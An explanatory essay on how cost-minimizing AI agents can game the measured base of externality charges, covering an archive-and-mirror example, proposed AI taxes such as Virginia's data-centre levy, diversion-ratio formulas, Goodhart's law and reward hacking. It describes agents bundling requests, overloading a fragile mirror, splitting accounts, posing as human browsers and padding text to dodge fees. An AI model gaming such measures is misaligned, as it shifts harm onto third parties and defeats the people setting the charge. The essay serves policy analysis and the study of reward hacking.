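# How optimizing AI agents can game the measured base of an externality charge

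## What a charge measures and how an agent can respond

An externality charge is a fee that makes whoever harms other people pay for that harm. Carbon taxes work this way, and researchers have begun to propose similar charges for AI systems. The fee has to be based on something countable, such as tonnes of fuel or requests to a server. An AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out many actions on its own, can lower its bill by doing less harm or by doing the same harm in a way that isn't counted.

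### Externalities and Pigou's remedy

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on others and that the person responsible does not pay. The standard treatment goes back to the English economist Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). As Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Pigou did not use the word, but he described how someone who serves a paying customer can also do a disservice to people outside the deal, who have no practical way to make him pay.

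Pigou gives factory smoke as an example. In a large town, it damages buildings and vegetables, and households spend more on washing clothes and on cleaning and lighting rooms. The factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for these losses, so he burns more coal than he would if he had to pay for them.

The owner and his customers cannot fix this by rewriting their contract, because the people who live under the smoke are not party to it. Pigou proposed that the state use a tax instead. A Pigouvian charge is a price per unit of an activity, set so that the actor pays for the harm the activity does to others. Suppose that burning one more tonne of coal does £2 of damage around the town, and that the state charges £2 a tonne. An owner who would gain £3 from burning the tonne still burns it, while one who would gain only £1 does not. Much of the charge's appeal is that the state does not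 have to tell either owner how to run a factory.

### Why charges fall on proxies

In that example, the state puts the charge on coal, but the harm comes from soot. The amount of coal is the base of the charge, the quantity the state uses to compute it. It is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a harm that is hard to measure.

Some harms are hard to measure because they are spread across many people. Soot does a little damage in each of thousands of households, and no inspector could add up all the laundry costs. Other harms arrive late. When an AI system absorbs personal data, Faivre and Cen note, the harm often stays latent until someone exposes or misuses the data. Still others vary so much from place to place that observing them properly would be expensive. A gallon of water drawn by a data centre does more harm in a dry region than where water is plentiful, but the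 meter records only the volume.

Faivre and Cen set three requirements for the base of a corrective tax: officials should be able to verify it from records, it should be as close as possible to the harmful activity, and the payer should be able to reduce it. These requirements can conflict. Weighing coal is cheaper than measuring soot, so a tax office will be tempted to tax coal by weight. An owner would then pay the same tax if he reduced the harm by fitting a chimney filter or increased it by buying the same weight of sootier coal.

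Pigou knew that his own illustrations had this defect. Britain taxed petrol and car licences and spent the proceeds on the roads, which motor cars wear out. He described this as applying the principle "in a very incomplete and partial manner". A driver who switches to a car of the same weight that burns less petrol pays less petrol tax but wears the road about as much as before.

### The archive and the mirror

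Consider a public archive that puts its records online for anyone to read. A company sends a fleet of 100 AI agents to collect them, and the traffic slows the site for everyone else. That slowdown is the externality. The archive responds by charging automated visitors a tenth of a cent per request, a request being one message that asks the server for something. The fleet sends 100,000 requests a day, each for a single record, so it pays $100 a day. The same records are also available from a mirror, a copy of the archive that volunteers run on a smaller server with no meter. (The figures are invented, here and wherever the example returns below.)

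Apart from the charge, this situation is familiar. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that demand for the 144 million files on Wikimedia Commons, the media library that serves Wikipedia, has grown significantly since the beginning of 2024. Smaller collections have also seen more traffic. For *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (2025), Weinberg surveyed galleries, libraries, archives and museums in April 2025 about bots, the programs that download pages automatically. Of the 43 institutions that answered, 39 had seen traffic rise, and 27 of those attributed at least part of the rise to bots gathering AI training data. As Weinberg says, institutions with a bot problem were probably more likely to answer. Many were also guessing at where the traffic came from.

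Requests are easy to count but are a poor measure of the slowdown. Websites keep copies of popular pages in a cache, which can serve them with few resources. Human readers mostly request those pages, while bots also request obscure ones that the main data centre has to supply. According to Wikimedia, bots account for 35% of its pageviews but 65% of its most expensive traffic, so a flat price per request would undercharge them.

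The harm a request does also depends on how much spare capacity the server has when it arrives. In Weinberg's example, a site goes from using 20% of its resources to 40% for a few hours, and readers notice nothing and costs barely change. If usage then climbs to 90% or 100%, servers can stop responding.

### Four responses to a charge

Slemrod and Yitzhaki's 2000 survey, *Tax Avoidance, Evasion, and Administration*, notes that people who face a new tax may not only buy less of the taxed thing but also give their accountant new instructions, change what they report or change the timing of their transactions. Faivre and Cen list three responses for an AI company: cut the taxed activity, substitute something less harmful, or pass the cost on to customers. They add that substitution serves the purpose of the charge only if it lowers net harm rather than just moving harm outside the base. This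 section does not treat passing the cost on separately, because customers who face the higher price have the same kinds of choice as the company. Four responses matter for an agent.

An agent can do less of the harmful activity. If four in ten of the fleet's requests are repeats, the agents can store the pages they fetch instead of requesting them again. The bill falls to $60 and the archive has less work to do. The size of that reduction in work depends on which requests stop, because the cache may have been serving repeated requests for popular pages with little work.

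An agent can switch to an uncharged activity. Suppose the archive allows up to 100 records per request. The agents bundle their queries, send 1,000 heavy requests instead of 100,000 light ones, and pay $1. The archive's database still has to look up 100,000 records. Bundling may save some overhead, or it may make matters worse if large queries tie up memory that other readers need, but the 99% fall in the bill is almost no evidence of either effect.

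An agent can move the activity outside the charge, in place or in time. For example, the fleet can download from the mirror instead of the archive. Suppose other readers use 70% of the archive's capacity and the fleet uses another 20%, so the archive runs at 90% and slows down. The mirror has a quarter of the archive's capacity, so the fleet's traffic would take up 80% of it. The mirror's own readers already use 30%, so it would fail. The fleet's bill would drop to zero and the archive would recover, but the total harm would probably go up. One of Weinberg's respondents reported a similar case within a single system. Bots discovered a semi-private archive that normally received a handful of visitors a day and immediately overwhelmed it, although other parts of the system coped with similar volumes. The fleet can also avoid the charge by acting earlier. If the charge starts on the first of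 the month, the fleet can download everything the day before.

An agent can change the measurement. Suppose the archive later waives the charge on the first 1,000 requests a day from each account, to spare ordinary readers. The company gives each of its 100 agents a separate account, so all 100,000 requests now fall within the allowance, though the load is the same. Real bots already use methods that would defeat this kind of count, though they do it to get past blocks, not to escape a bill. Weinberg cites a November 2024 warning to libraries about harvesters that changed their user-agent string, the text that software uses to identify itself, from one request to the next. Some harvesters each used more than 200 network addresses at once.

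Only doing less is sure to reduce the harm. The other three responses may reduce it, leave it unchanged or increase it, depending on what lies outside the base. A fleet that delays its downloads until the small hours may relieve the archive considerably. Wikipedia offers its content as bulk downloads, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) sees no excuse for crawling its pages one by one instead. If a charge on requests pushed crawlers towards the bulk files, they would be switching to an uncharged activity and everyone would be better off. The archive in the example is in a worse position because the mirror next to it is fragile.

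### Avoidance and evasion

Avoidance means lowering the bill, without a false report, by changing what the charge counts without an equal fall in the harm. Evasion involves a false report, or at least knowingly breaking the rules. The Tax Policy Center's *Tax Cheats, Dodgers, Avoiders, And Evaders* gives the legal definition of evasion as a voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty, such as when a business owner deducts a family car that he knows he never uses for work. According to the same article, nobody can agree on how to use the terms.

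In the archive example, the line between avoidance and evasion is fairly clear. If the terms of service allow one account per agent, opening 100 accounts is avoidance. If they allow one per company and the fleet registers under invented names, it is evasion. It is also evasion to label an agent's traffic as a person's web browser where the rules require agents to declare themselves. Bundled requests and the mirror involve no falsehood.

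Evasion and avoidance call for different remedies. Audits and fines can deter false reports, but an auditor who examines the bundling fleet will find accurate accounts. To deal with avoidance, the archive has to change the charge itself, which it has the power to do, for instance by pricing records instead of requests. Slemrod and Yitzhaki observe that economists naturally treat a response such as working fewer hours as a fixed matter of preferences, whereas the size of avoidance and evasion depends on policy. The designer of a charge therefore partly decides how far payers can shrink their bills.

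### What optimizing adds

An optimizing agent searches all available actions for the one that completes its task at the lowest total cost, including the bill. The search ignores the purpose of the charge. In the example, the daily bill is $60 for doing less, $1 for bundling, and nothing for using the mirror or the separate accounts. Unless the cheaper options cost much more to set up, the agent will rank doing less last, even though it is the only response sure to help the archive. Meanwhile, the archive's records will show chargeable requests falling by 99% or more, which looks like a great success.

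People often pass up such savings because they do not know the rules, cannot be bothered, or think it wrong to exploit them. The Tax Policy Center's range of taxpayers has at one end the compulsively honest, who may even pay tax they do not owe. A program that minimizes its bill has none of these restraints unless someone builds them in. It can also experiment at little cost. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on markets of interacting agents, raises the concern that when an action costs almost nothing, agents may flood services with rapid requests and probe them for weaknesses. A fleet of agents could probe a price list in the same way, by trying many patterns of requests and keeping whichever produces the smallest bill.

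This is a limiting case. No real agent searches every option, and a developer may have trained one to leave a struggling volunteer server alone. But a rule against lying would not be enough, because it would stop evasion while still allowing every form of avoidance.

A designer can reduce an agent's side effects by adding an impact penalty to its objective, a term that lowers its score for changing the world beyond what its task needs. The designer computes the penalty against a baseline, such as what would have happened had the agent done nothing. This gives the agent a reason to limit side effects even when no one charges for them.

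Someone else owns the fleet, so the archive cannot install such a penalty and can only set a price. Whether that is good enough depends on three questions. When a charge falls on a proxy, where does the harm move, and how much of it moves? How did people and firms respond when governments and exchanges charged them on an imperfect base? Can an external price have the same effect as a penalty in the agent's objective, or does the agent only learn from it what is being measured?

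## Charges proposed for AI and what each one leaves out

Governments have barely begun to charge for the harm that AI does, so most claims about how companies or agents would respond are predictions. The proposed charges have very different bases. Some researchers would charge an agent for individual actions, such as sending a message. Legislators mostly want to charge companies based on their electricity use, revenue or tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

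### Fees on what agents write and send

Tomašev and colleagues imagine a market in which AI agents trade services. They would charge any agent that uses a disproportionate share of computing power, clutters shared information or adds to risks that threaten the whole market. Their main example is a shared vector database, which stores each passage of text as a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. Agents search it for material to use in their answers. If one agent fills it with near-copies of existing passages, the others get worse results and pay more for each search.

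The proposed remedy is a fee that software calculates whenever an agent submits a passage, and that rises with the passage's similarity to already verified entries. An agent would pay a lot to add text that is 95% redundant and little to add new, verifiable information. Tomašev and colleagues concede that this approach depends heavily on context, because redundancy is sometimes harmless or even desirable. To apply the fee more widely, designers would need a separate way to estimate the value of information for each kind of problem.

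How agents would respond can only be inferred. An agent that wanted to reduce the charge on redundant text would try to lower its similarity score. Swapping a few words probably wouldn't be enough, since the score is meant to reflect meaning, but heavier rewording or padding might work. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a passage costs 10 cents if it scores 95% and 1 cent if it scores below 50%. An agent with 1,000 redundant summaries would owe $100. If it added a page of unrelated text to each summary and the scores fell below 50%, it would owe $10, and the database would hold 1,000 pages of filler in addition to the summaries. The agent could also invent details to make old information look new, or submit all its copies at once, before any of them counts as a verified entry.

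Tomašev and colleagues recommend hiding the details of a market's monitoring from its agents to prevent gaming. Secrecy would protect a fee less well, because an agent can see what it pays and find the cheapest wording by trial and error.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest micro-taxes, tiny charges on each interaction between agents. These are modeled on the Tobin tax, a small tax on financial transactions meant to discourage rapid trading. Micro-taxes would discourage brute-force haggling and the floods of cheap requests, described earlier, that might set off a sudden crash. The researchers say micro-taxes would also have risks and downsides but do not specify them.

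Bundling is a likely problem, as with the archive's charge per request. An agent that puts 1,000 offers in a single message pays for only one message, and the recipient still has 1,000 offers to consider. Bundling would help if the harm came from the number of connections, but not if it came from the work of reading offers. A company could also merge several agents into one larger program, whose internal traffic would not count as messages between agents. Useful messages would cost as much as spam, so an agent would pay extra to ask another agent to check its work.

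### A fee for each task handed to an agent

When people send agents to read websites for them, the websites lose advertising income. Hasan (2025), in *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets*, models this loss and works out a fee to correct it. In the model, an advertiser values an ad at *v* if a human sees it and at nothing if an agent does, since agents don't buy things. Advertisers know what share of the traffic comes from agents, *a*, but cannot tell whether a given view is from a human or an agent, so they pay the average value, *v*(1 − *a*), for every view. If *v* is 5 cents and agents make up 20% of traffic, the price per view falls to 4 cents.

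People in the model delegate their browsing whenever it benefits them, ignoring the loss to publishers. Each delegation costs publishers *v* and earns the AI provider a profit, *m*, which Hasan counts as a gain to society. The correct fee per delegation is therefore *v* − *m*. With *v* at 5 cents and *m* at 1 cent, the fee is 4 cents. Someone who values the convenience of delegating at 3 cents now reads the page in person, while someone who values it at 6 cents still sends the agent. A government could collect the fee as a tax. Or publishers could jointly charge AI providers the fee for each query, and the providers would pass it on to users.

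Hasan treats one delegation as one unit of traffic, but a person can ask an agent to look up one train or to compare 500 hotels. A fee per delegation would probably lead people to combine several tasks into one delegation. A fee per query would give the provider a reason to fetch a page once and answer many users from the stored copy, so the publisher would lose many readers and collect one fee. Whoever collects the fee also has to tell agents from humans, which Hasan's advertisers cannot do. An agent that passed for a human would avoid the fee and still lower the value of the ads.

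Hasan concludes that an individual publisher always does better by charging agents than by blocking them or doing nothing. But Hasan assumes that the publisher keeps the same share of agent traffic however high its toll, so the only limit on the toll is the cost of tolling, which rises with the toll's square. Real agents could switch to a free site with similar content, as the fleet in the archive example switched to the mirror.

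### Tokens, computing time, electricity and size

Faivre and Cen examine broader taxes on the AI industry and ask which activities each tax base would miss. One option is a tax on tokens or on API calls, the requests that a customer's software sends to a provider's model. It would cover everyday use of AI but miss most model training, which also uses electricity and water. It could also encourage companies to develop AI in-house. Faivre and Cen doubt that many would do so if the tax were low, because building a model from scratch is expensive. But a company can avoid most of that expense by downloading an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run.

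Tokens are also an inconsistent unit because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Under a flat charge per token, a provider could switch to longer tokens and pay less tax for much the same computing. If the tax were a percentage of the price, a provider could sell tokens cheaply and make its money on something else, unless audits or standard rates prevented it.

A tax on purchases of data-centre computing time would cover training as well as everyday use. Its main weakness, according to Faivre and Cen, is that large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres. Officials could close that gap by taxing all use of a data centre, including the owner's. Internal use has no sale price, so they would have to charge by the hour or some other unit. An hourly charge would be the same for an old chip and a much faster new one.

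Charges on electricity and water have the widest coverage, and utilities already meter both. The data centre's operator would pay and would probably raise its prices to AI companies. Operators are predicted to respond by moving to a state or country with lower taxes, which would move the strain on power and water supplies there too. Officials would also have to decide whether to charge for all data-centre work or only for AI. Faivre and Cen ask, for example, whether electricity used to produce search results counts as AI-related if those results later help to train a model.

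A charge on electricity consumption rewards a data centre for using less, while a charge on reserved capacity rewards it for forecasting its needs accurately. Ohio charges for reserved capacity, though through a utility tariff rather than a tax. For up to 12 years, large data centres must pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity, even if they use less. This is meant to stop utilities from passing the cost of unneeded capacity on to households. However, once a data centre has reserved the power, the tariff gives it little reason to save electricity.

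Some taxes would apply only to models above a certain size, measured by the computing used to train them or by their number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Faivre and Cen expect companies to restructure to stay below such cutoffs. A company might relabel a system or split into several specialized firms. They raise the alternative of taxing all the data-centre activity of any firm that advertises an AI product, but some firms would presumably then stop advertising their products as AI.

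Faivre and Cen also discuss harm to artists and writers whose work is used as training data. That harm is hard to measure, so a government might instead tax the number of training samples not generated by a machine. A company could respond by having a model paraphrase human works and training on the paraphrases, much as an agent might disguise redundant text in the database. A tax credit for paying creators would have similar problems. Companies would favour a few large licensing deals if the credit depended on the total paid, and many small payments if it depended on the number of creators paid. For harms such as privacy loss and discrimination, Faivre and Cen doubt that a tax is appropriate at all.

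The table sets out the main bases. The responses in its first three rows are inferences, and the rest are Faivre and Cen's predictions.

| Base | Harm intended | Harm missed | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to existing database entries | Clutter in a shared database | Filler and false details that look new | Reword or pad redundant text |
| Messages between agents | Spam, brute-force haggling and probing | The work of handling a long message | Bundle messages or merge agents |
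| Tasks delegated to an agent | Lost advertising income | Extra pages read for each task | Combine tasks |
| Tokens or API calls | Strain on power and water; lost payroll tax | Most training | Develop or run models in-house |
| Purchased computing time | Strain on power and water | Computing in a company's own data centres | Build data centres |
| Electricity and water | Strain on power and water | Differences in harm between places | Relocate |
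| Size of model | Risks from large models | Harm from systems just below the cutoff | Restructure around the cutoff |

### Correcting harm and raising money

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the tax is for. Faivre and Cen distinguish taxes that correct harm from taxes that pay for regulators or redistribute money. The rate of a corrective tax should be close to the harm that one more unit does. A tax meant to raise money can be based on profits or revenue, even if it tracks no particular harm.

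The same result can therefore count as a success at reducing harm and a failure at raising revenue. Suppose that token sales fall by half after a government taxes them. If the strain on power and water falls too, the tax has reduced the harm but raised less than planned. If companies have moved the same work to their own models, the government has lost the revenue and the harm continues.

Much of the American debate is about revenue. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, so the government stands to lose a lot if AI replaces workers. He adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A tax on tokens or company revenue would still collect money from them. Ramzanali also has other aims for taxes, such as discouraging layoffs and making data centres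 bear the costs they impose on communities, but these call for different tax bases.

### Where the taxes stood at the end of 2026

By June 2026, progressives' proposals ranged from taxes on tokens to a tax on data centres' energy use (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). A House bill from Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee would tax major AI companies on the value of their tokens or on their revenue from AI services, whichever raises more (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). The rates would start at 2% of token value and 3% of revenue while unemployment is 5% or less, and would rise with unemployment. The money would create jobs in areas such as construction and child care.

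The bill's revenue option would make some avoidance harder. A company that cut its token prices and charged more for other AI services would lower the figure based on tokens but not the one based on revenue. The revenue option also includes certain transactions with affiliated companies, which could limit the savings from selling to a subsidiary. But the bill is a crude corrective tax because its rate depends on national unemployment. A company whose products replace thousands of workers would pay the same rate as one whose products replace none.

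Several senators have proposed different bases. Osmonbekov reports that Elizabeth Warren wants a tax based partly on data centres' energy use, and that Ron Wyden has proposed a new excise tax alongside changes to how the government taxes AI data centres. Bernie Sanders, he also reports, would impose a one-time 50% tax payable in shares. According to Infostart's *AI- és robotadót szorgalmaznak* (2026), Sanders's tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in AI revenue. That cutoff would give companies a reason to restructure to stay below it.

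All of these were still proposals when Infostart described them in mid-October, with the White House favouring deregulation. On 18 November, Legal 500's *Why AI Demands A New Tax Conversation* (2026) described the American policy debate as only beginning to take shape. Token and compute taxes therefore appear to have still been untried in the United States. Governments elsewhere already collect general consumption taxes on digital and cloud services, as Faivre and Cen note, but these do not single out AI.

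In June 2026 Virginia enacted a tax of 1.1 cents on each kilowatt-hour that a data centre consumes, which Mondaq's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* calls the first of its kind. It took effect on 1 July. National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) reports that the tax also covers electricity that a data centre generates for itself, so an operator can't avoid it by installing its own generators. But the definition of a data centre includes a one-megawatt capacity threshold, which a small operator might try to stay under.

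The state will collect no more than $600 million a year and will refund any excess in proportion to what each operator paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, operators reach that cap at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. Beyond that point, the industry's total bill stays the same however much more electricity it uses. If operators used twice as much, the effective rate would fall to about half a cent per kilowatt-hour, though a single operator would still save money by using less.

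Virginia also kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment, so it taxes the power used by machines it subsidizes. Governor Abigail Spanberger says the tax is meant to make data centres "pay their fair share". The Augusta Free Press column *Spanberger takes a victory lap on her dubious win on data centers* argues that the expected $600 million a year is only about a third of the $1.9 billion that the exemptions cost the state.

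Virginia scheduled its first collection for September 2026, too late to learn much from that year's records about whether operators cut their consumption or moved elsewhere. The tax expires after 30 June 2028, so a company planning a new data centre could also avoid it by delaying the opening past that date.

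## The theory of charging a proxy

Whether a charge on a proxy does any good depends on how much activity it shifts to places where the activity isn't charged, and on how much damage the activity does there. With one charge and one way to avoid it, a short formula gives the best price. Economists and computer scientists have also proved more general results about agents that optimize an incomplete measure. Most of these results concern pay schemes or an AI system's own objective, so their assumptions only partly fit a charge.

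### The best charge when a substitute goes uncharged

Let *x* be the amount of the charged activity and *y* the amount of an uncharged activity that serves the same purpose. Each unit of *x* does harm *h* to other people, and each unit of *y* does harm *g*. An authority can charge *t* for each unit of *x* but cannot charge for *y*.

The diversion ratio, *L*, is the number of units of *y* added for each unit of *x* removed when the charge rises. If the fleet sends 100 fewer requests to the archive and 30 more to the mirror, *L* is 0.3. The term comes from merger economics, where it means the share of a product's lost customers who go to a particular rival.

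Suppose the authority raises the charge just enough to make the payer give up one unit of *x*. The payer loses something worth *t*, because a payer who valued the unit at more than the charge would have kept it. Other people escape harm of *h*. Meanwhile *L* units of *y* appear. They bring the payer no net benefit, since a payer adds *y* until the last unit is worth only what it costs to obtain, but they do *gL* of harm to others. The money collected moves from payer to authority and cancels out. Society's net gain is therefore *h* − *t* − *gL*. The authority should keep raising the charge until that gain reaches zero, at

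t* = h − gL

Calculus gives the same answer. Let *B*(*x*, *y*) be the payer's benefit after the cost of using the uncharged route. The payer chooses *x* so that ∂*B*/∂*x* = *t*, and *y* so that ∂*B*/∂*y* = 0. Society's total is *B* − *hx* − *gy*, which changes with the charge at the rate (*t* − *h*)d*x*/d*t* − *g*d*y*/d*t*. Since d*y*/d*t* = −*L*d*x*/d*t*, the rate equals (*t* − *h* + *gL*)d*x*/d*t*, which is zero when *t* = *h* − *gL*. If *L* changes as the charge rises, the *L* in this formula is its value at the best charge.

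With no diversion, the formula reduces to Pigou's charge, *t* = *h*. The same is true when the uncharged activity is harmless, however much of it appears, so a charge that sends crawlers to bulk downloads is not a concern. If the payer uses the two activities together, *L* is negative and the best charge is higher than *h*, because discouraging the charged activity also discourages the uncharged one.

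A charge can also increase total harm. Removing one unit of *x* takes away harm of *h* and adds *gL*, so a small charge reduces total harm only if *gL* is less than *h*. If the two activities are equally harmful per unit, the charge increases harm only when more than one unit of *y* replaces each lost unit of *x*. That could happen if the uncharged route were less efficient, for example if the fleet needed three requests to the mirror to replace one to the archive.

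This reasoning belongs to a line of work on taxing related goods. In *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities*, Green and Sheshinski (1976) considered harms for which the ideal tax would differ from person to person. Such a tax may be too costly to run, so they looked for the best feasible one. If the harmful good has no substitutes or complements, the government should tax only that good. If it has some, the government can also tax or subsidize them. Green and Sheshinski give an example in which the best policy acts only on related goods, even though a direct tax is available. An archive that cannot charge for the mirror might likewise subsidize bulk downloads. Later work on the problem includes *Externality-Correcting Taxes and Regulation* (Christiansen and Smith, 2012), which considers taxes and rules together.

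### The archive and its mirror

The archive example shows how much the diversion ratio matters. One unit of use is 10,000 requests a day and one unit of money is $10, so a charge of 1 is a tenth of a cent per request, as before. The fleet sends *x* units to the archive and *y* to the mirror, a total of *Q*. The records are worth 10*Q* − *Q*²/2 to the fleet's owner, so each extra unit is worth less than the last. Without a charge, the fleet stops at 10 units, or 100,000 requests a day.

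Using the mirror takes the fleet *ky*²/2 in extra work, such as finding out which records the mirror holds and whether they are current. The number *k* sets this avoidance cost, which is the extra work of reaching the same end by a route the charge does not count. A unit of use does harm of 1 at the archive and 1.5 at the mirror, which has a smaller server. The figures and the formulas for value and cost are invented.

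The fleet keeps sending requests until the next unit is worth as much as the charge, so *Q* = 10 − *t*. It moves requests to the mirror until the next unit costs as much to move as it saves, so *y* = *t*/*k*. That leaves *x* = 10 − *t* − *t*/*k*. Raising the charge by one unit adds 1/*k* to *y* and takes 1 + 1/*k* from *x*, and dividing the first by the second gives *L* = 1/(1 + *k*).

Without a charge, the fleet leaves the mirror alone and total harm is 10. The table shows the results of a charge of 1, which would be correct if the mirror did not exist. Revenue equals *x*, because the fleet pays 1 for each unit.

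| *k* | Diversion ratio | Revenue | Use of the mirror | Total harm | Best charge by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 8.89 | 0.11 | 9.06 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.25 |
| 1/9 | 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 13.5 | −0.35 |

The charge works almost as Pigou intended when the mirror is hard to use (*k* = 9), but when the mirror is easy to use (*k* = 1/9), the fleet stops using the archive and total harm rises by 35%.

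The negative charge in the last row would be a subsidy for using the archive. A subsidy could help if it drew the fleet back from the mirror, but without a charge the fleet isn't using the mirror, and *y* cannot fall below zero. Paying the fleet would only bring more traffic to the archive, so the best policy in that case is no charge.

In the middle row, a charge of 1 reduces harm but leaves society worse off. Harm falls by 0.5, but the fleet loses 0.5 in value from the requests it gives up and spends another 0.5 on using the mirror. The archive should charge only 0.25, so that the fleet has less reason to spend money on avoidance.

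Even the best charge on the archive alone may achieve little. If the archive could charge for both routes according to their harm, the fleet would cut its use by one unit and not use the mirror, and society would gain 0.5. With a charge on the archive alone, society gains at most about 0.40 when *k* is 9, about 0.06 when *k* is 1, and nothing when *k* is 1/9.

### When R² measures what a charge can achieve

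An authority often knows how closely the base it charges tracks the harm but not how payers will respond. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, show that the authority can sometimes choose a tax and judge how well it works without knowing the response. They fit a straight line that predicts each product's harm from the quantity the government taxes. R² is the share of the variation in harm that the line accounts for. Under certain conditions, the line gives the best available tax on each product, and R² gives the share of the possible gain that this tax achieves.

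This gain is the improvement over a flat tax that charges every product for the average harm. A base with an R² of zero could therefore still support a useful flat tax, but it would not help charge harmful products more than harmless ones.

Jacobsen and colleagues take two of their examples from cars. The American government bases its fuel-economy rules on a laboratory test from 1978, although it has a more accurate one. Regressing the new ratings on the old gives an R² above 0.97, so the old test loses very little, provided that officials correct for its overall bias. The rating is a much worse proxy for lifetime emissions, because people may drive one model many more miles than another with the same rating before scrapping it, and rules based on the rating treat the two alike. Here R² is 0.29, and Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that such rules recover only about a quarter to a third of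 the gain from a policy that also counts a car's working life.

The result rests on three main assumptions. The harm each product does must not change with taxes. Demand must respond linearly to taxes, at least over the relevant range. The errors in the tax, meaning the gaps between each product's tax and the harm it does, must be unrelated to how strongly buyers respond to the product's price or which products they treat as close substitutes. The model also excludes new technology and new products.

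Agents that try to lower their bills can break the first assumption. Suppose the archive charges by the amount of data it sends back. Cached and uncached pages are one megabyte each and cause 0 and 2 cents of harm, respectively. Scanned images and database searches are three megabytes each and cause 4 and 6 cents. The best linear charge is 1 cent for a small reply and 5 cents for a large one, which is off by 1 cent for each kind of request. The squared errors add up to 4, compared with 20 for a flat charge of 3 cents, so R² is 1 − 4/20, or 0.8.

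Suppose the fleet asks for its search results compressed to one megabyte, at no cost. The database does the same work, but the charge for a search falls from 5 cents to 1. The squared errors now add up to 28. If the four kinds of request are not substitutes and respond equally to price, the loss is proportional to that sum, so the charge is now worse than the flat one. The archive could refit the line, but R² would be only about 0.07. The earlier R² of 0.8 was accurate for the traffic before the charge, but it did not predict how well the line would fit afterward.

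Substitution can also make R² misleading even if the harm of each product stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues show that, all else being equal, R² understates the gain if products with similar errors are close substitutes. Under avoidance, close substitutes are more likely to have different errors, since an agent looks for a close substitute whose harm the charge undercounts. By the same logic, R² would then overstate the gain.

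### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law describes this kind of problem. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Strathern later generalized the point, saying that a measure stops measuring well once people make it their target.

That claim is too strong if taken literally. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the narrower point that a proxy's correlation with what people want in some reference set of cases does not establish that maximizing the proxy will maximize what they want. It adds that not every proxy is harmful and that stronger optimization does not always make things worse. In the archive example, the same proxy works well when *k* is 9 and badly when *k* is 1/9.

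A proxy's reliability also depends on its largest errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines what happens as an optimizer selects ever higher scores on a proxy that contains error. If extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme values of the true goal, the highest scores come mostly from error. Under the weak form of Goodhart's law, further optimization doesn't improve the true goal, and under the strong form it makes the true goal worse.

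The fleet's bills in the original archive example fit this pattern. A modest reduction might well have reflected a real reduction in harm, but the lowest bills all came from what the meter did not measure.

Some computer scientists build the initial correlation into their definitions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under some base policy (a rule for choosing actions). *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the accompanying definition of a hackable proxy, in which the policy that maximizes the proxy does worse, by the true reward, than the policy the designer started with. A regulator faces a similar problem when it estimates R² from the traffic before a charge and payers then change that traffic pattern. Judged by harm alone, the proxy is hackable for the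 fleet with *k* = 1/9, because total harm ends up higher than before the charge.

### Measuring one task out of several

In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem in the workplace, where workers have several tasks and an employer can measure only some of them well. Their central result, as *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) summarises it, is that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. A teacher paid by test scores, for example, may neglect whatever the test leaves out. If the neglected task matters enough, the employer may do best to pay a flat wage with no bonus, much as the archive with an easily used mirror does best to charge nothing.

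For this to happen, the tasks have to compete for the worker's effort. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls tasks substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on another, and complements when it lowers that cost. A charge for requests can involve either. If the fleet still needs the same records each day, making fewer requests to the archive means making more to the mirror. But if the fleet stores downloaded pages to save on archive requests, it may also need fewer pages from the mirror.

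The employer in Holmström and Milgrom's model can also redesign the job, for instance by giving the unmeasured task to someone else, while the archive has no say in how the company runs its fleet. Their model includes the risk that bonuses based on noisy measures make a worker's pay depend on luck. This risk matters less for a metered charge because a server can count requests almost perfectly, though requests are the wrong thing for the archive to count.

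### Attributes that the measure omits

An AI system's objective may leave out much of what people care about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares these gaps to those in contracts, which often omit things that nobody can observe or that would cost too much to verify. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when an agent optimizes an incomplete objective without limit.

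In the model, a person values several attributes of the world and would like more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The agent's objective includes only some of these attributes. If the agent settles at a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that its objective includes.

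Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the process with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system optimizes only revenue and engagement quality.

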